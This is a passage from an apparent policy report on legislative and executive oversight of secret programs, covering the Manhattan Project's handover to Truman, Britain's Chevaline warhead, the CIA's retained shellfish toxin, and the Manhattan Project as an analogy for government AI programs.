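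Patterson's *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (1945) also described how the arrangement was becoming harder to maintain. The project employed 120,000 people, and members of Congress were hearing from constituents about waste and expensive housing. Two weeks earlier, Patterson had told a House subcommittee that the project had cost $1.2 billion so far. He declined to answer several other questions, and the members did not object. But Albert Engel, a Michigan Republican on the subcommittee for military appropriations, threatened to demand an investigation unless he learned more. Engel was known for turning up at military sites to look for waste, and Patterson had persuaded him not to visit this project a year before.

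Patterson and Groves met Engel and two of his colleagues. Patterson said he did not know the nature of the project himself, but vouched for it by citing Bush and the quality of its contractors. If that was true, the official who supervised much of the money could not judge what it was buying. With a spending bill due on the House floor within days, Patterson advised Stimson to show Engel a rough breakdown of the cost of land, housing and roads, which he thought would satisfy Engel "for the time being". Engel and a few colleagues finally toured the Oak Ridge plant in Tennessee that spring, after Truman had become president. Groves later wrote that they were impressed enough to ask whether the site needed more money, though Edmondson warns against taking Groves's stories at face value.

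### What Truman knew as senator and vice president

Truman had tried to examine the project as a senator. From 1941 he chaired a Senate committee that investigated waste in defense spending, and its staff noticed the enormous plant the Army was building near Pasco, Washington, to make plutonium. In June 1943 Stimson telephoned him, said the plant was part of a very important secret development, and asked him to leave it alone. Truman agreed at once. When his committee returned to the subject in 1944, Stimson refused to let it in.

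The committee's usual questions about contracts, wages and housing could be answered without revealing nuclear secrets. Stimson could have cleared one or two investigators to ask them, but he gave the committee only his assurance. Truman still heard hints, and in July 1943 he wrote to his friend Judge Lewis Schwellenbach that he had heard the land was for a plant connected with a secret weapon that would make a terrific explosion.

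Truman learned no more from Roosevelt during his 82 days as vice president, which began on January 20, 1945. His predecessor, Henry Wallace, had been much better informed. In 1941, according to Atomic Archive, Roosevelt put Wallace in the Top Policy Group with Stimson, Marshall, Bush and the chemist James Conant to make the broad decisions on uranium. Roosevelt chose whom to tell, and the vice presidency carried no right to know.

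### The handover of April 1945

On the evening of April 12, after Truman had taken the oath and met the cabinet, Stimson stayed behind. Truman recalled in his memoirs that Stimson told him about an immense project to develop an explosive of almost unbelievable power but said he could not give more detail yet, which left Truman puzzled. The next day James Byrnes, who had directed economic mobilization under Roosevelt, told him that the explosive might be powerful enough to destroy the whole world.

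No one arranged a proper briefing until twelve days after Truman took office. On April 24, Stimson (1945) asked in *Letter from Henry Stimson to Truman* for a talk about "a highly secret matter". He wrote that he had not pressed the subject because of the strain on the new president, but that it now affected American foreign relations so much that Truman ought to know about it without further delay. Truman saw him the next day, and Groves joined them.

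They brought two papers. *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (Groves, 1945) described the program in 23 pages. It covered the plants, the security rules, cooperation with Britain, the state of foreign research, the funding, and the plan for using the weapon. Groves estimated that each bomb would equal 5,000 to 20,000 tons of TNT.

In his three-page *Memorandum discussed with the President*, Stimson (1945) predicted that the United States would probably have a bomb within four months and could not keep its monopoly indefinitely. He warned that small nations, or even groups, might one day build such weapons in secret, and that controlling the weapons would require inspections and "internal controls" of a kind no country had contemplated. He also told Truman that a select committee was being formed to recommend action to the executive and the legislature once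 secrecy was no longer in full effect.

The historian Alex Wellerstein writes in *The Most Awful Responsibility* that the meeting lasted no more than 45 minutes, and he doubts that anyone could have absorbed so much new material in that time. Groves remembered Truman interrupting to complain that he didn't like reading papers. Stimson answered that they could not make the report any shorter because the project was so big. Groves was relieved that Truman, who had once investigated military waste, showed no concern about the cost. According to Stimson's diary entry for that day, quoted in Slavin's *When the president said yes to the bomb*, Truman said he now understood perfectly why Stimson had kept Truman's committee out.

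Stimson and Groves could brief Truman because a president's death, unlike an election defeat, does not remove the cabinet. Stimson remained secretary of war until September 1945, and Marshall, Bush and Groves also kept their posts. If Roosevelt had lost the 1944 election, Stimson would probably have left office with him in January 1945, and no law would have required him to tell the winner anything. But the officials who stayed on had also built the weapon, and all of Truman's advisers who knew the program had a stake in it.

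### What Truman could still change

By late April the government had built the plants and was training aircrews. On April 27, two days after Truman's briefing, a committee of officers and scientists met to discuss targets. Truman could still decide whether to use the bomb, where, with what warning, and what to tell the Soviet Union. In his memoirs, Groves described Truman's part as noninterference, a decision not to upset existing plans. He also told an interviewer around 1963 that there was no formal presidential paper ordering the bombing of a particular place after a particular date.

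Truman received most of his advice through the Interim Committee, the select committee that Stimson had mentioned. Its members included Bush, Conant and Byrnes, who sat as Truman's representative, but nobody from Congress. Its scientific advisers included J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that designed the bomb. The committee met on May 31 and June 1 and recommended using the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning. Stimson reported its views to Truman on June 6, according to Atomic Archive.

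Even after these briefings, Truman may have misunderstood the plan. He backed Stimson in removing Kyoto from the target list, against Groves's wishes, and then wrote in his journal on July 25 that the target would be "a purely military one". Wellerstein disagrees with most scholars and argues that Truman sincerely believed this. He also thinks it unclear whether Truman knew the Army would drop two bombs in quick succession, since a telegram Truman saw on July 24 gave dates only for bombs of the type already tested.

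On August 10, the day after the second bomb destroyed much of Nagasaki, Groves reported that a third would be ready within about a week. Marshall wrote on the report that nobody was to drop the bomb on Japan without the president's express authority. That afternoon Truman told his cabinet that he had ordered a halt to the atomic bombing because he could not bear the thought of killing another 100,000 people. He had been president for almost four months before he asserted direct control over the weapon, and he did so only after seeing the destruction it had caused.

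Historians can follow these events closely because the program's managers kept good records. Stimson dictated his diary most nights. In late 1944 Groves commissioned an official history, which has a chapter on contacts with legislators. The Black Vault's *Manhattan District History* lists it as 36 volumes. The legislators wrote down as little as possible. According to a letter in the University of Oklahoma archives, Thomas later had to ask Groves for help compiling a legislative history. Thomas wanted to explain how the government could have spent so much without Congress knowing.

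A new official who relied on Groves's history would have been misled about espionage. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the bomb laboratory, was giving its secrets to the Soviet Union, but a page of the history credits prompt action with stopping any substantial leak to foreign spies. *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (Aftergood, 2014) quotes that page, which the government did not release until September 2014.

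### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

Congress learned what it had funded when an atomic bomb destroyed Hiroshima on August 6, 1945, and legislators began competing to control the technology. By October, the War Department had a bill ready that would have created a powerful atomic energy commission and sharply limited the president's power to remove its members. The officials who had run the program in secret had also written the first plan for governing it in peacetime. Truman supported the bill at first, then privately withdrew his endorsement.

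Brien McMahon, a first-term senator from Connecticut, persuaded the Senate to set up a special committee, held public hearings and drafted a rival bill. Truman signed it as the Atomic Energy Act on August 1, 1946. The act gave the program to an Atomic Energy Commission of five civilians, whom the president could remove. It also created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy to oversee the commission. Each chamber supplied nine members, no more than five of them from the same party. The commission had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed" of its activities.

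The Congressional Research Service describes the joint committee as one of the most powerful in the history of Congress, but it was fairly passive until 1949. It then began pressing the commission to expand its programs, and one scholar credits it with the decision to develop the hydrogen bomb. From 1951, the commission had to submit certain decisions to the committee and wait 30 days, during which Congress could block them. A 1954 law required the Defense Department, like the commission, to keep the committee informed of its atomic work, and required every other agency to answer the committee's questions on the subject. From 1955, the committee also wrote yearly bills authorizing parts of the commission's program, and by 1963 these covered everything the commission did.

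The joint committee was unusually good at keeping its knowledge through elections. Members could serve without giving up other committee seats and could stay as long as they were reelected, so few left. A Republican replaced McMahon as chair in 1947 and McMahon returned to the post in 1949, but most of the members who understood the program remained. The committee had a staff of about twenty, when the law limited most committees to four professionals and six clerks.

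The committee also learned to use personnel changes in the executive branch. Lewis Strauss, who chaired the commission from 1953, withheld some information, arguing that he was also the president's confidential adviser. When his term ended in 1958, the committee's senators agreed to confirm his successor, John McCone, only after McCone assured them that he shared their view of how to run the commission.

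The rest of Congress was not kept informed. Senator Stuart Symington served on the Armed Services Committee for eighteen years without learning how many atomic weapons the military had or where it kept them. He found out after joining the joint committee in 1971, and was shocked by how close its staff were to the Navy officers promoting nuclear submarines. Representative Craig Hosmer, another member, had complained in 1960 that nobody could clearly tell which policies the committee decided and which the commission decided. Green and Rosenthal thought the committee's essence was its "positive sense of mission", meaning its commitment to developing nuclear energy.

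That commitment became a liability as the public grew worried about reactor safety and the spread of nuclear weapons. In 1976 the campaign group Common Cause called the committee a "huckster for the nuclear power industry". By then Congress had broken up the Atomic Energy Commission, which critics faulted for both promoting and regulating nuclear power, and other committees had taken over parts of the joint committee's work. Both chambers voted to abolish the joint committee in August 1977, and the law took effect that September (U.S. Congress, 1977). The joint committee's duties passed to several other committees, and the U.S. Code still requires the Defense Department to keep the committees responsible for nuclear security fully and currently informed.

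In 2004 the commission on the September 11 attacks suggested a similar joint committee for intelligence, but Congress did not create one. Congress could not fully copy the original now, because in 1983 the Supreme Court struck down the legislative veto, which had made the 30-day waits effective.

### The Manhattan Project as a model for AI

American officials now often cite the project as a model for AI. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI before China does. Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. That November, President Trump also invoked the wartime project in his order launching the Genesis Mission, which aims to combine the Energy Department's laboratories and data with private AI.

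Supporters of a Manhattan Project for AI argue that AI needs more coordination and money than the market will provide. CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI* reports wide interest in linking research to infrastructure and to long government-backed contracts for AI companies. A reader commenting on the essay *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* thought the cost of very powerful AI, the secrecy it would require and the power it would confer could push the government toward nationalization. The Atomic Energy Act suggests another argument for state ownership. When one public agency controlled the technology, Congress could order it to tell a single committee everything, but no committee has that right over private AI companies.

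The comparison is also weakest on ownership. The federal government owned the bomb project, but according to a commentary in the South China Morning Post, it is merely a tenant of private companies in the Genesis Mission. According to an article in Lawfare, advanced AI will probably be closer to a general-purpose technology, whose value depends on how widely people use it, than to a "wonder weapon" whose mere existence would decide a conflict. The National Interest's *China Is Winning the AI Race With America's Own Manhattan Project Lessons* (2025) accepts the wartime project as a guide but argues that Americans have misread it, while China has learned to invest in talent and steady research funding rather than a crash program. Tooze (2026), in *Against historic normalization*, distrusts such comparisons altogether, because people tend to choose episodes that ended tolerably and take comfort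 from them.

In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (September 2026) argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. She accepts one part of the comparison, which is that the head of an AI company can decide alone to release a model that others might use to cause great harm, just as a US president can order a nuclear launch alone. But a released model does its damage later, through the people who misuse it, so controlling one decision maker is not enough. She wants the government to have time and space to deal with the dangers of advanced AI, which is hard to reconcile with a race.

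The race with Germany was partly an illusion. *Are you really in a race* points out that Germany had decided against a full bomb program in 1942, and advises experts to be careful when officials stress secrecy. By the end of 1944 American investigators in Europe had found strong evidence that Germany had no bomb, but in February 1945 Patterson was still refusing to answer legislators' questions. The seven legislators who had approved the money had no staff they were allowed to consult. A joint committee with its own staff might have asked whether the original reason for hurrying still held.

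CAFE's *Is America Really at War Over AI* raises the most important objection for oversight, that the Manhattan Project escaped most civilian checks because the country was fighting a world war, and competition with China is not a war. A secret program to train an AI model could also be much harder for legislators to notice. Engel and Truman grew suspicious because the Army was buying land, building towns and hiring tens of thousands of workers, while an AI program could use existing data centers and a much smaller staff.

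## Britain's Chevaline warhead program under four prime ministers

Britain's Chevaline program gave outsiders far less to notice than the Manhattan Project had. Engineers at existing laboratories and companies were rebuilding the front end of a missile the Royal Navy already had, so the program needed no new towns. The work continued under Edward Heath, Harold Wilson, James Callaghan and Margaret Thatcher. Ministers did not name it in Parliament until January 24, 1980, when the estimated cost had reached about £1 billion.

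Britain agreed in 1963 to buy Polaris missiles from the United States and armed them with British warheads. Each missile carried three warheads, which flew close together toward a single target. By the late 1960s the Soviet Union was building defenses around Moscow, and one interceptor exploding above the atmosphere might have destroyed all three warheads. Chevaline replaced one warhead with a carrier that could maneuver in space and release decoys, so that the defenders would face more apparent targets than they had interceptors.

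### Four governments and a few ministers

Wilson's first government commissioned studies of a Polaris upgrade in December 1967, although the Treasury wanted Britain to abandon nuclear weapons. The following summer, Lord Rothschild dissented from an official inquiry into Aldermaston, the laboratory that designed the warheads. He warned that improving Polaris would bring "additional open-ended expenditure", according to the British Academy's *Chronology* of nuclear decisions.

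Heath, a Conservative, inherited the studies in June 1970 and made the decisions about the project with three colleagues: the foreign secretary, Alec Douglas-Home, the defence secretary, Lord Carrington, and the chancellor, Anthony Barber. They met on September 12, 1973, because the research money would run out at the end of the month, and they approved more funding. On October 30 they approved full development. Barber objected to the cost. The chronology contains no discussion of the project by Heath's full Cabinet.

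Wilson returned to office in March 1974 with a minority Labour government and a party that included many opponents of nuclear weapons. A month later he approved a nuclear test in Nevada that Heath's government had planned for the project. He had consulted only his foreign secretary, Callaghan, and his chancellor, Denis Healey, and he then had to justify the test to his Cabinet. *Introduction*, a commentary on the Cabinet papers by Quinlan, a former head of the Defence Ministry's civil service, describes Wilson as explaining himself "almost apologetically" and then, under pressure, submitting a paper to fill out the explanation.

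The Defence and Oversea Policy Committee, a Cabinet committee that Wilson chaired, considered the nuclear force that September. Labour then won the October election after renouncing "a new generation of strategic nuclear weapons" in its manifesto. On November 20 Wilson told the full Cabinet that the committee had unanimously decided to keep the existing force. He said the improvements it needed were "relatively cheap" and did not amount to new missiles. Some ministers dissented, but the Cabinet agreed.

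Callaghan became prime minister in April 1976. That December, Britain cut spending to obtain a loan from the International Monetary Fund, and the cuts briefly put the whole Polaris force in doubt. In 1977 the estimated cost of Chevaline reached £810 million, but Callaghan and a small group of ministers decided to continue. The chronology does not show them going back to the full Cabinet, which had approved a relatively cheap project three years earlier.

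Accounts differ on what the Cabinet knew about Chevaline. Robert Sheldon, the Labour chairman of the Public Accounts Committee, which checks government spending for the House of Commons, complained in 1984 that members of the Cabinet had been "completely unaware" of the project (Hansard, the official record of Parliament, 1984). Taken literally, this was an overstatement, since Wilson's ministers had heard about improvements to Polaris. But a minister could have remembered that conversation and still known nothing of a project called Chevaline that cost several times the first estimate, which may explain the disagreement.

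Thatcher took office on May 4, 1979. In June her defence secretary, Francis Pym, told the Commons that the government would continue "the programme to modernise the present Polaris force" (Hansard, 1979). The following January he announced the programme's name, purpose and total cost in what he called the first Commons debate on nuclear weapons policy for 15 years. He credited Heath's government with pressing ahead with the work and Labour with sustaining it (Hansard, 1980).

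Thatcher consulted no more widely than her predecessors had. In December 1979, a small Cabinet committee called MISC 7 chose the American Trident missile to replace Polaris. She told the full Cabinet on July 15, 1980, the day of the public announcement. John Nott, then trade secretary, recalled asking whether the Cabinet should have a briefing on such a large decision. Nobody supported him, and the discussion lasted about 30 seconds. Nott later became defence secretary, and he insisted on a full briefing when the government switched to a later model of Trident. The Cabinet received it in January 1982.

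By 1982, it was hard to establish which government was responsible for Chevaline. Viscount Trenchard, a Conservative defence minister, told the House of Lords that Heath's government had decided only "in principle" and that Labour had taken the main funding decisions in 1974. Heath's ministers had in fact approved development in October 1973. When peers asked Trenchard when Parliament had first heard of the project, he did not have the date and promised to write to them (Hansard, 1982).

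### A billion pounds under a general heading

The estimates below are not all on the same basis, and the two from 1974 may cover different parts of the work. The figures in 1972 prices are adjusted for the decade's high inflation.

| Date | Estimate at the time | In 1972 prices | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | £175 million | £175 million | Hansard |
| July 1974 | About £170 million over ten years | Not given | British Academy |
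| 1974 funding decision | £240 million | Not given | Hansard |
| 1977 | £810 million | £494 million | British Academy |
| January 1980 | About £1,000 million | £530 million | British Academy |

Inflation accounts for much of the rise, but the cost still tripled in real terms. Nearly all of that real increase came before the 1977 decision to continue the program. By the time Parliament heard about the overrun, it could therefore do little except record it. Pym said in 1980 that development was close to completion.

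Parliament had voted the money every year without knowing what it was for. The government asks for defence funds under a few broad headings, and Hansard (1980) places Chevaline's spending within "Vote 2 of the Supply Estimates Class I". An MP who read the estimates would have seen the total for that heading, but nothing to show that it included a new weapon. Even after Pym's announcement, the government refused to give yearly figures because they might reveal the phasing and scope of the work.

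Attlee's Labour government had hidden the cost of Britain's first atomic bomb in the same way, and Winston Churchill did not end the practice after he returned to power in 1951. The British Academy's *The Nuclear Certificate* describes his amazement, on his return, at how successfully Labour had concealed about £100 million from Parliament.

The Public Accounts Committee reported on Chevaline in 1982 under Joel Barnett, who had been the Treasury minister responsible for public spending throughout the Labour governments of 1974 to 1979. In his summary of the report for the Commons, Barnett's successor, Sheldon, said the project had cost several times its original estimate in real terms and was running about five years late. The committee objected to how the money was managed and to ministers having spent so much without accounting to Parliament, which Sheldon called "unsatisfactory and unacceptable".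 It took no position on whether Britain needed the weapon.

Some of the delay had ordinary causes, which former ministers and officials discussed with historians at a meeting transcribed in the British Academy's *Cabinets and the Bomb workshop* (2007). Frank Panton, a former defence scientist, said the government first put Aldermaston in charge of the project, though it had never run anything like it, and that one contractor failed at a vital part and had to be replaced. Ronald Mason, the Defence Ministry's chief scientific adviser from 1977, remembered trouble with plutonium production. In 1974, an outside committee could have asked about Aldermaston's inexperience without learning how the decoys worked.

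### Papers that new ministers do not see

By convention rather than statute, British ministers do not normally see the papers of a previous government formed by another party. The convention mainly covers Cabinet papers, but also officials' advice and ministers' comments on it. It lets people in government write frankly without giving their opponents material to use against them. The Cabinet Secretary, the country's most senior civil servant, controls access and must ask the former prime minister before opening such papers to a successor. Former ministers may return to read papers from their own time in office. An American president, by contrast, can ask for a predecessor's records when official business requires them.

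The convention matters more because Britain has almost no transition between governments. Voters removed Callaghan on May 3, 1979, and Thatcher was prime minister the next day. Permanent civil servants stay in their posts and know what the closed files contain, so they have to tell new ministers what they need to know for the next decision, while withholding what the last ministers said to one another.

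A new prime minister can be briefed on a secret program quickly. Churchill won the election of October 25, 1951, and had received a briefing on Attlee's atomic bomb by November 21. A second briefing on December 12, within seven weeks of the election, covered how Attlee's ministers had concealed the bomb's cost, which Parliament had not learned in several years. Two days later Churchill approved a test in Australia.

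Callaghan went further than the convention required. In 1978 he had commissioned a study, led by Mason and the diplomat Antony Duff, of what should replace Polaris, and had kept it from his full Cabinet. On his last day in office he left instructions that Thatcher should have it. Peter Hennessy, the historian who chaired the workshop, called this unusual. The study helped her choose Trident, but it did not explain how Chevaline had gone wrong.

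Politicians also carried knowledge across elections. Carrington, who had obtained approval for Chevaline in 1973, sat on MISC 7 six years later as Thatcher's foreign secretary. Healey had been defence secretary when the studies began and was chancellor during the most expensive years. Opponents sometimes confided in each other. In February 1964, before Labour came to power, Healey privately sought the Conservative defence secretary's reaction to Labour's plans for Polaris. In the United States, a defeated president's appointees seldom return to the same subject that quickly, so a secret program there depends more on career officials and files.

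### Whether continuity made the program accountable

Continuity kept the work going. Panton estimated that each new government in the 1960s took six months to a year to reach a decision on nuclear projects, and said this happened four times in ten years. The scientists still had money while they waited. Kevin Tebbit, a later head of the Defence Ministry's civil service, defended this on practical grounds. Haddon, in an article on the workshop, quotes him as saying politicians forget that "everything has to keep happening when they are not paying attention", or they will lose the option to continue.

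He had a point, because a team of weapons designers is hard to reassemble. But this reasoning makes continuing the default, and a new minister who hesitates for a year has in practice paid for another year's work. By June 1974 Wilson's officials could report that the government had already spent £50 million and that cancellation would cast doubt on Britain's determination to confront the Soviet Union. Both statements may have been true, but they left ministers little room to treat the project as undecided.

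Officials also shaped which questions reached ministers. David Young, who worked on nuclear policy at the Defence Ministry from 1971 to 1973, served a working party under the ministry's chief scientist, Hermann Bondi, that considered whether Britain needed to threaten Moscow at all. If the ability to destroy Minsk would deter a Soviet attack on Britain alone, unimproved Polaris missiles would be enough. Hennessy found no trace of this argument in the papers that Heath's ministers discussed in 1973.

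Quinlan replied that the interceptors exploded so high that they protected tens of thousands of square miles around Moscow, and that the 1972 treaty limiting them might not last. Ministers might well have accepted this serious reply, but they apparently chose a very expensive upgrade without hearing the case for managing without one. Young also recalled a suspicion that the project was partly meant to keep Aldermaston's scientists employed, though Quinlan denied that the scientists had pushed for it.

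Mason's work is the strongest evidence that continuity helped accountability. He was a professor, not a career civil servant, but he served as chief scientific adviser from 1977 to 1983 and stayed in the post when the government changed in 1979. Soon after he arrived, he joined the committee steering Chevaline, saw the program's delays and its demands on scarce engineers, and decided that Britain should never again develop such a system alone. His 1978 study with Duff recommended buying Trident instead. He helped pass the lesson of Chevaline to two governments of different parties.

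Even so, the officials answered only to the few ministers who had approved the project or chosen to continue it. Each prime minister knew enough to stop Chevaline, but none had to defend its rising cost to anyone who could overrule them. Barber, the only chancellor known to have fought it hard, lost. Civil servants preserved the knowledge needed for accountability, but they had no authority to share it with Parliament or to decide on their own that the project had been secret for too long.

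### The case for secrecy, and the reply

Quinlan gives three reasons for keeping Chevaline secret. First, the government did not want to help the Soviet Union, and memories of British spy scandals were still fresh. Second, the engineering was so difficult that success seemed uncertain for years. If the government had announced an upgrade that then failed, Moscow would have learned that Polaris might not get through. Third, Labour prime ministers did not want to give senior colleagues who opposed nuclear weapons an opening to attack the project.

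The first two are reasons to withhold a design or delay a public announcement, but they do not explain why ministers could not tell the chairman of the Public Accounts Committee the total cost in confidence. The third is a reason to keep the project from people entitled to judge it. Young recalled the frustration of Treasury officials and other civil servants when told that certain questions were off limits, and warned against underestimating "the power of unnecessary secrecy" in steering decisions. Nott thought a leak from the Cabinet would even have strengthened deterrence, since the weapon was meant to impress the Soviet leadership.

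Pym's announcement partly supports the critics. He described the decoys and the maneuvering carrier in general terms and gave the total cost, while keeping the details secret. By then, however, the trials had gone well, so there was little risk of having to admit failure. The change of government probably also made disclosure easier, because Thatcher had no large anti-nuclear faction in her Cabinet and Labour shared the blame for the cost. No parliamentary inquiry had forced the disclosure.

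### What Parliament can see now

After the 1982 report, the Defence Ministry began sending the Public Accounts Committee a confidential yearly statement on its major projects. The threshold for inclusion was at first £100 million over a project's life. From 1983 the statement also included projects that might later qualify, once the ministry had spent more than £10 million defining them. Chevaline would have passed that threshold long before its cost tripled.

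But a paper attached to the committee's own 1982 report already allowed the ministry to withhold information even from the committee when the national interest required it, as George Younger, then defence secretary, reminded MPs (Hansard, 1987). This exception led to a scandal over Zircon, a planned spy satellite that was missing from the yearly statement. In *Secret Society and Zircon*, an archive of the affair, the journalist Campbell accuses the government of breaking a "solemn promise" by hiding half a billion pounds of spending. Ministers replied that they were following the agreed rules.

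Those rules assigned oversight of the most secret projects to an auditor instead of the committee. Hansard's *Major projects expenditure* says that the ministry must tell the National Audit Office about an excluded project by the time it would first have appeared in the statement, and that the office keeps access to the papers. The head of the office, the Comptroller and Auditor General, decides when to tell the committee's chairman. The Comptroller has been an officer of the House of Commons since 1983 and now serves a single ten-year term, so an election does not remove the one outsider who knows about the project. This arrangement is better than the one for Chevaline, provided the ministry reports the project and the auditor judges correctly when to tell the chairman.

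A separate body, the Intelligence and Security Committee, oversees MI5, MI6, the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, and intelligence work in some other departments, including the Ministry of Defence. Parliament created the committee in 1994 and strengthened it in 2013. The prime minister nominates its nine members from both Houses, and Parliament appoints them. The agencies must give the committee what it asks for unless a minister vetoes disclosure, but it can normally examine operations only after they have ended. Elections interrupt its work. After the December 2019 election, a new committee did not form until July 2020.

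In 2025 Lord Beamish, chairman of Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, warned that the committee had too little money and staff to do its job. He also objected that the Cabinet Office controlled the committee's money and staff even though the committee oversees parts of that office. That July a court lifted an order that had concealed a Defence Ministry leak of data about Afghans seeking refuge in Britain, and the committee complained that nobody had told it. Conservative ministers had obtained the order in 2023 and briefed John Healey, then Labour's defence spokesman, that December, but most of his future Cabinet colleagues learned of the leak only after the 2024 election.

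A secret AI program at GCHQ would fall within the Intelligence and Security Committee's remit, but a Defence Ministry program for nuclear or special forces might not, because that remit largely excludes both. In *New select committee proposed to provide scrutiny of highly confidential spending* (2024), the Public Accounts Committee called for a new body to cover those areas, where it thought there were probably failing projects that Parliament could neither see nor influence. The gap remained when the Public Accounts Committee examined the ministry's 2024–25 accounts. According to the UK Defence Journal's *MPs press for scrutiny of rising nuclear spending*, nuclear work took £10.9 billion that year, or 18 percent of the defence budget, and the committee again said that Parliament was not getting enough information about it.

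## The toxins the CIA kept after Nixon's order to destroy them, 1969 to 1975

In 1970 a few CIA scientists kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin from a secret program that President Richard Nixon had ordered the government to end. Nixon had renounced biological weapons and toxins, which are poisons that living things produce, and had announced to the world that the United States would destroy its stocks. The toxin stayed in a storeroom freezer in Washington, and the CIA's leaders found out about it only in May 1975, after Nixon had resigned and the agency had changed directors twice. A Senate committee chaired by Frank Church of Idaho questioned the people involved that September. Most public knowledge of the case comes from the committee's hearing record, *Intelligence Activities* (1976).

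### Nixon's orders

Soon after taking office in 1969, Nixon ordered a study of chemical and biological weapons. He explained in his *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (Public Papers of the Presidents, 1969) that there had been no such review in more than 15 years and that the policy's aims had become unclear. On November 25 he announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and limit its research to defenses such as immunization. He asked the Defense Department to recommend how to dispose of the existing stocks. The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, describes him as eager for publicity and a reputation as a peacemaker.

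Toxins were a borderline case because they are chemicals that come from living organisms. Officials from several agencies studied the question, and on February 14, 1970, the White House announced that the policy covered toxins, whether produced by organisms or by chemical synthesis. Nixon ordered the destruction of all toxin weapons and of any toxin stocks not needed for defensive research. On February 20, a secret memorandum, NSDM 44, informed several senior officials of the decision, including the CIA's director, Richard Helms.

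Nixon also received progress reports. Irwin (1971), in *Annual Review of US Chemical Warfare and Biological Research Program*, told him that the committee of under secretaries would keep monitoring toxin research and report again that November. In January 1973 a National Security Council committee assured him that disposal of the biological weapons was virtually complete. But these committees could report only on stocks they knew about. Helms testified that he did not recall telling Nixon or his study group about the CIA's stock, and that he would not normally have revealed a secret activity to such a group. He suggested that Nixon might have known about the project from his eight years as vice president, but admitted that he had no idea whether this was true.

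### A project that two or three officers knew about

The CIA's stock came from a joint project with the Army, code-named MKNAOMI. Under a May 1952 agreement, the CIA paid for work by the Special Operations Division at Fort Detrick, Maryland, the Army's biological weapons laboratory. The agency wanted a suicide pill that worked faster than cyanide, drugs to quiet guard dogs, and weapons that left no trace. William Colby, the CIA's director in 1975, knew of only one operation for which the shellfish toxin had been issued. Gary Powers carried some on a pin hidden in a silver dollar when the Soviet Union shot down his U-2 spy plane in 1960, but did not use it.

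The project cost about $3 million over 18 years. By the late 1960s it consisted of little more than a stockpile that the Army stored for the CIA at Fort Detrick. The stockpile included agents that cause tuberculosis and brucellosis. Only two or three CIA officers at a time had access to the project, and they wrote little down.

### How the toxin reached the storeroom

Nathan Gordon, who ran the chemistry branch of the CIA's Technical Services Division, learned of both of Nixon's decisions from newspapers and then obtained the press releases. He testified that he never saw NSDM 44. On February 16, 1970, he drafted a memorandum for Thomas Karamessines, the head of covert operations, to send to Helms. In it, Gordon wrote that the CIA's stock was not on Fort Detrick's inventory and that, if Helms wished to keep it, a private laboratory in Baltimore would store it for up to $75,000 a year. Gordon's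 superior, Sidney Gottlieb, decided not to forward the draft, and Helms and Karamessines both testified that they never saw it.

Helms, Karamessines and Gottlieb agreed in conversation to end the project. Gordon went to Fort Detrick and told the Army to do as it saw fit with everything it held for the CIA. By his account, an Army project officer telephoned some days later and offered to return the CIA's 5 grams of shellfish toxin before listing the rest for destruction. Gordon discussed the offer with his own project officer and a consultant, and they accepted. They put the containers in a freezer without logging them and did not tell their superiors, including Gottlieb.

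Colby gave a different order of events, based on what the retired branch chief had told the CIA that June. In Colby's account, the toxin was already in Washington when Gottlieb told Gordon to have Fort Detrick destroy the CIA's materials, and Gordon left the toxin out of the request. If so, the affair is harder to explain as a misunderstanding, but no document shows which version is right.

The containers held about 11 grams of shellfish toxin. Gordon's draft had listed 5.2 grams as the CIA's, and an Army inventory from the same week listed 2.8 grams as the Army's own, which left about 3 grams that appeared on neither list. A label on one can named a Public Health Service laboratory in Rhode Island. Robert Andrews, an adviser to the Pentagon's general counsel, confirmed to the Church Committee that no Defense Department inventory showed 11 grams. The cans carried a warning not to use the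 contents unless directed by "P600", and none of the CIA witnesses who were asked knew who or what that was. According to Church, the freezer held about a third of all the shellfish toxin ever produced. A CIA official estimated that it could kill at least 14,000 people if swallowed, and many more if injected.

### How the CIA found it

In 1973 James Schlesinger, who had succeeded Helms, told employees to report any past activity that might be improper. Colby repeated the request several times after he became director. In late April 1975 an officer who had not worked directly on the project mentioned Fort Detrick.

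Colby assigned the inquiry to Sayre Stevens, a senior CIA scientist. Stevens admitted that he did not pursue the matter vigorously at first, because people who should have known about the project had played down an earlier inspector general's report on it. The CIA filed sensitive work under code names, and Colby did not know the one for this project until an officer remembered it. The name led to a few files. People who had known the project believed that the Army had destroyed everything, but nobody could find a record confirming it, so the staff searched the CIA's own storerooms. They found the toxin on May 20, less than two months after an international treaty banning such stockpiles took effect. The CIA informed the White House and the chairmen of its four oversight committees, and told Church's committee in mid-June.

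### Why the order failed

Colby told the senators that a middle-ranking officer had made a wrong decision, and Helms called the case "an aberration", according to Time's *Of Dart Guns and Poisons*. Gordon accepted the blame for himself and his two colleagues, but said that they had regarded shellfish toxin as a chemical and that Nixon's order applied only to the military. Senator Walter Mondale replied that the February announcement had been written to settle the first point. Gordon's own draft had also listed shellfish toxin among the materials affected. Stevens said more simply that the scientists knew how hard the toxin was to extract and "could not bear to have it destroyed". His explanation is more convincing than the legal arguments, since Gordon never asked a lawyer about them.

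Gordon's superiors had made the order easy to misread or ignore. Mondale said neither the committee nor the CIA could find any written instruction within the agency to look for toxins or destroy them. Helms answered that a secret organization that put everything in writing would come to a halt, and that speaking to Karamessines and Gottlieb was as good as writing "in letters of blood". Karamessines testified that he had told Gottlieb to return anything the CIA itself held to Fort Detrick for destruction, and that Gottlieb had reported that he had carried out his instructions. Gordon testified that no such order ever reached him. Either Gottlieb did not pass it on or Gordon disregarded it, and without a written record the senators could not tell which. Gottlieb might have told them, but he did not testify at the September hearings.

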